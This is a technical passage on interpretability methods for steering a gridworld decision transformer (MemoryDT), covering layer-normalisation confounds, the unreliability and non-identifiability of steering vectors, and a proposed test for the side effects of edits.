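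Removing a direction tests whether the network normally relies on it. If an experimenter sets the instruction feature halfway between its key and ball values, MemoryDT should lose most of its preference for the matching object. If it still finds that object reliably, it must also be getting the instruction from somewhere else. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the channels that tracked a convolutional network's goal, a piece of cheese. The edits only partly redirected the network, and moving the cheese itself worked better. Subtracting a vector for the cheese's presence made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

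The experimenter should also compare the edited activations with those from many unedited episodes. This is especially important in MemoryDT because of layer normalisation. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 just before a final normalisation step, and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 that favours no action. The total length doubles to about 20, so normalisation roughly halves the original stream's contribution and every difference between logits. A lead of 5 logits for "left" over "drop" falls to 2.5, and "left" goes from 148 times as probable as "drop" to 12 times. The action probabilities would become more even although the edit carried no information about the task.

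Finally, an edit should be tested from starting positions that were not used to find the direction. In the obstacle model, a direction found while the agent approached the goal from above should be tested on approaches from the left, because Bloom's ablations implicated different components in his two examples. MemoryDT has only four layouts, so its held-out cases should include views from positions off the usual route.

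### Averages can hide failures

Steering can work on average and still fail in many individual cases, as Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations with and without the behaviour. All seven ways of prompting the model to obtain these vectors worked on average, but about a third of individual answers moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

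Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. MemoryDT's instruction is close to an ideal case at the first observation. The observation token is a sum, so replacing a key with a ball of the same colour on the same square always changes the token by the same vector. After the first layer, the change can depend on the targets and the requested return, so an experimenter would have to measure how similar the directions are.

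The same averaging method would fail for "the correct turn is left". The two layouts where left is correct contain one of each instruction and one of each target layout, and so do the two where right is correct. The average first observations are identical, so the steering vector is zero. Later layers might still represent the correct turn along one direction, after combining the instruction with the target layout.

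Steering may also weaken in new contexts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments from 2024 by Daniel Tan and colleagues, who added instructions that either supported or opposed the behaviour. The vectors had smaller effects in these tests, and generalised best when the model showed the behaviour without steering. In a gridworld, a steering strength chosen at a high requested return may therefore not work at a low one. These results again come from language models, and gridworld models may behave differently.

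### Many directions can have the same effect

An edit can be reliable and still not reveal a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from a first-order approximation. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ to an activation $h$ changes the logits $o$ by

$$o(h + \alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha J v$$

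where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of $h$. If $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and behaviour alone cannot show which of them the network "really" uses.

For MemoryDT, Bloom and Bailey measured one logit difference in each of eight conditions. To first order, each measurement depends on one weighted sum of the edit's 256 entries, so at least 248 independent directions could be added to the instruction feature without changing any of the eight results. Their case for the feature is stronger because they found it in the learned embeddings before testing its effect on the turn.

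More measurements reduce the ambiguity. $J$ depends on the input, so a direction with no effect at one position may have an effect at another. The proof doesn't account for this, because it uses the same $v_0$ for all prompts. MemoryDT's seven actions provide six independent logit differences per situation. In principle, 43 sufficiently different situations would be enough for every direction to have an effect in at least one of them, though the Memory task may not offer that much variety.

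Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two language models. In their main test, classifier scores for the generated text differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. Venkatesh and Kurapath count any difference below 0.2 as negligible.

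The paper's logit measurements weaken this conclusion. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the next-token logits by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as the steering vector did, so these directions did affect the models' output. The paper emphasises that this change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activations $\sqrt 2$ times as far as adding one, so length alone predicts that adding would change the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing. In one of the models, the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. The experiment mainly shows that a coarse measure of behaviour can miss large changes in the output. MemoryDT's left-minus-right logit difference is similarly coarse, because it leaves out five of the seven actions.

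### A proposed side-effect test for MemoryDT

Those five actions could help distinguish an edit of the instruction from an edit of the return, since a low return makes them more probable and a changed instruction should not. No published study appears to have run the test proposed below.

It borrows a distinction from Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, who separate the total probability a model gives to a list of answers from the way that total divides among them. For the two turns, let

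$$M = P(\text{left}) + P(\text{right}), \qquad q = \frac{P(\text{right})}{M}$$

The left-minus-right logit difference determines $q$ but not $M$. In the "look back" layout at a requested return of 0, Bloom's figures imply that $q$ is about 0.99 and $M$ about 0.89. An edit could match this value of $q$ exactly and still produce a different $M$.

The test would have three steps:

1. Run the unedited model in all four layouts at a requested return of 0.892. Repeat the runs with a request of 0, then with the real instruction swapped at 0.892. Record all seven action probabilities at the split and along the corridor.
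2. Apply the candidate edit at 0.892, and adjust its strength until $q$ matches the real change that the edit is supposed to imitate.
3. Compare $M$, and the probabilities of useless actions such as "drop" and "done", with those in the unedited runs.

| Edit at a request of 0.892 | Turn, where the real change reverses it | Useless actions at the split | Useless actions in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
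| Lower the represented return | reverses | rise as they do at a request of 0 | rise as they do at a request of 0 |
| Reverse the instruction | reverses | match a real instruction swap | little change |
| Both | returns to the original | rise | rise |

The corridor provides a check separate from the turn. The agent should walk forward there whatever the instruction is, so an instruction edit should have little effect.

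Subtracting $0.892w$ from all nine return tokens is the same as requesting 0, so if it doesn't reproduce every side effect of that request, the code contains an error. The informative places to test are deeper in the network, such as the output of the middle MLP, where Bloom's patch had a large effect.

If the edit reversed the turn without spreading the probabilities, we could conclude that it had not lowered the represented return as a whole, but it could still have changed something computed from the return. The network may use the return in two separate places, one that selects the object and another that spreads the probabilities. Editing only the signal that selects the object would then reverse the turn and leave the spread of the probabilities unchanged.

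Extra useless actions would also not be enough to show that an edit changed the model's representation of the return, since an oversized edit can flatten the probabilities through layer normalisation. The experimenter would have to check that the same actions became more probable, by similar amounts, as under a real request of 0. The edit might also have changed a representation of how noisy the agent is. MemoryDT may have learned to represent this separately from the return, because it was trained to imitate one agent sampled at two temperatures. An edit that lowered $M$ and left $q$ unchanged would suggest that it had acted on the noise representation.
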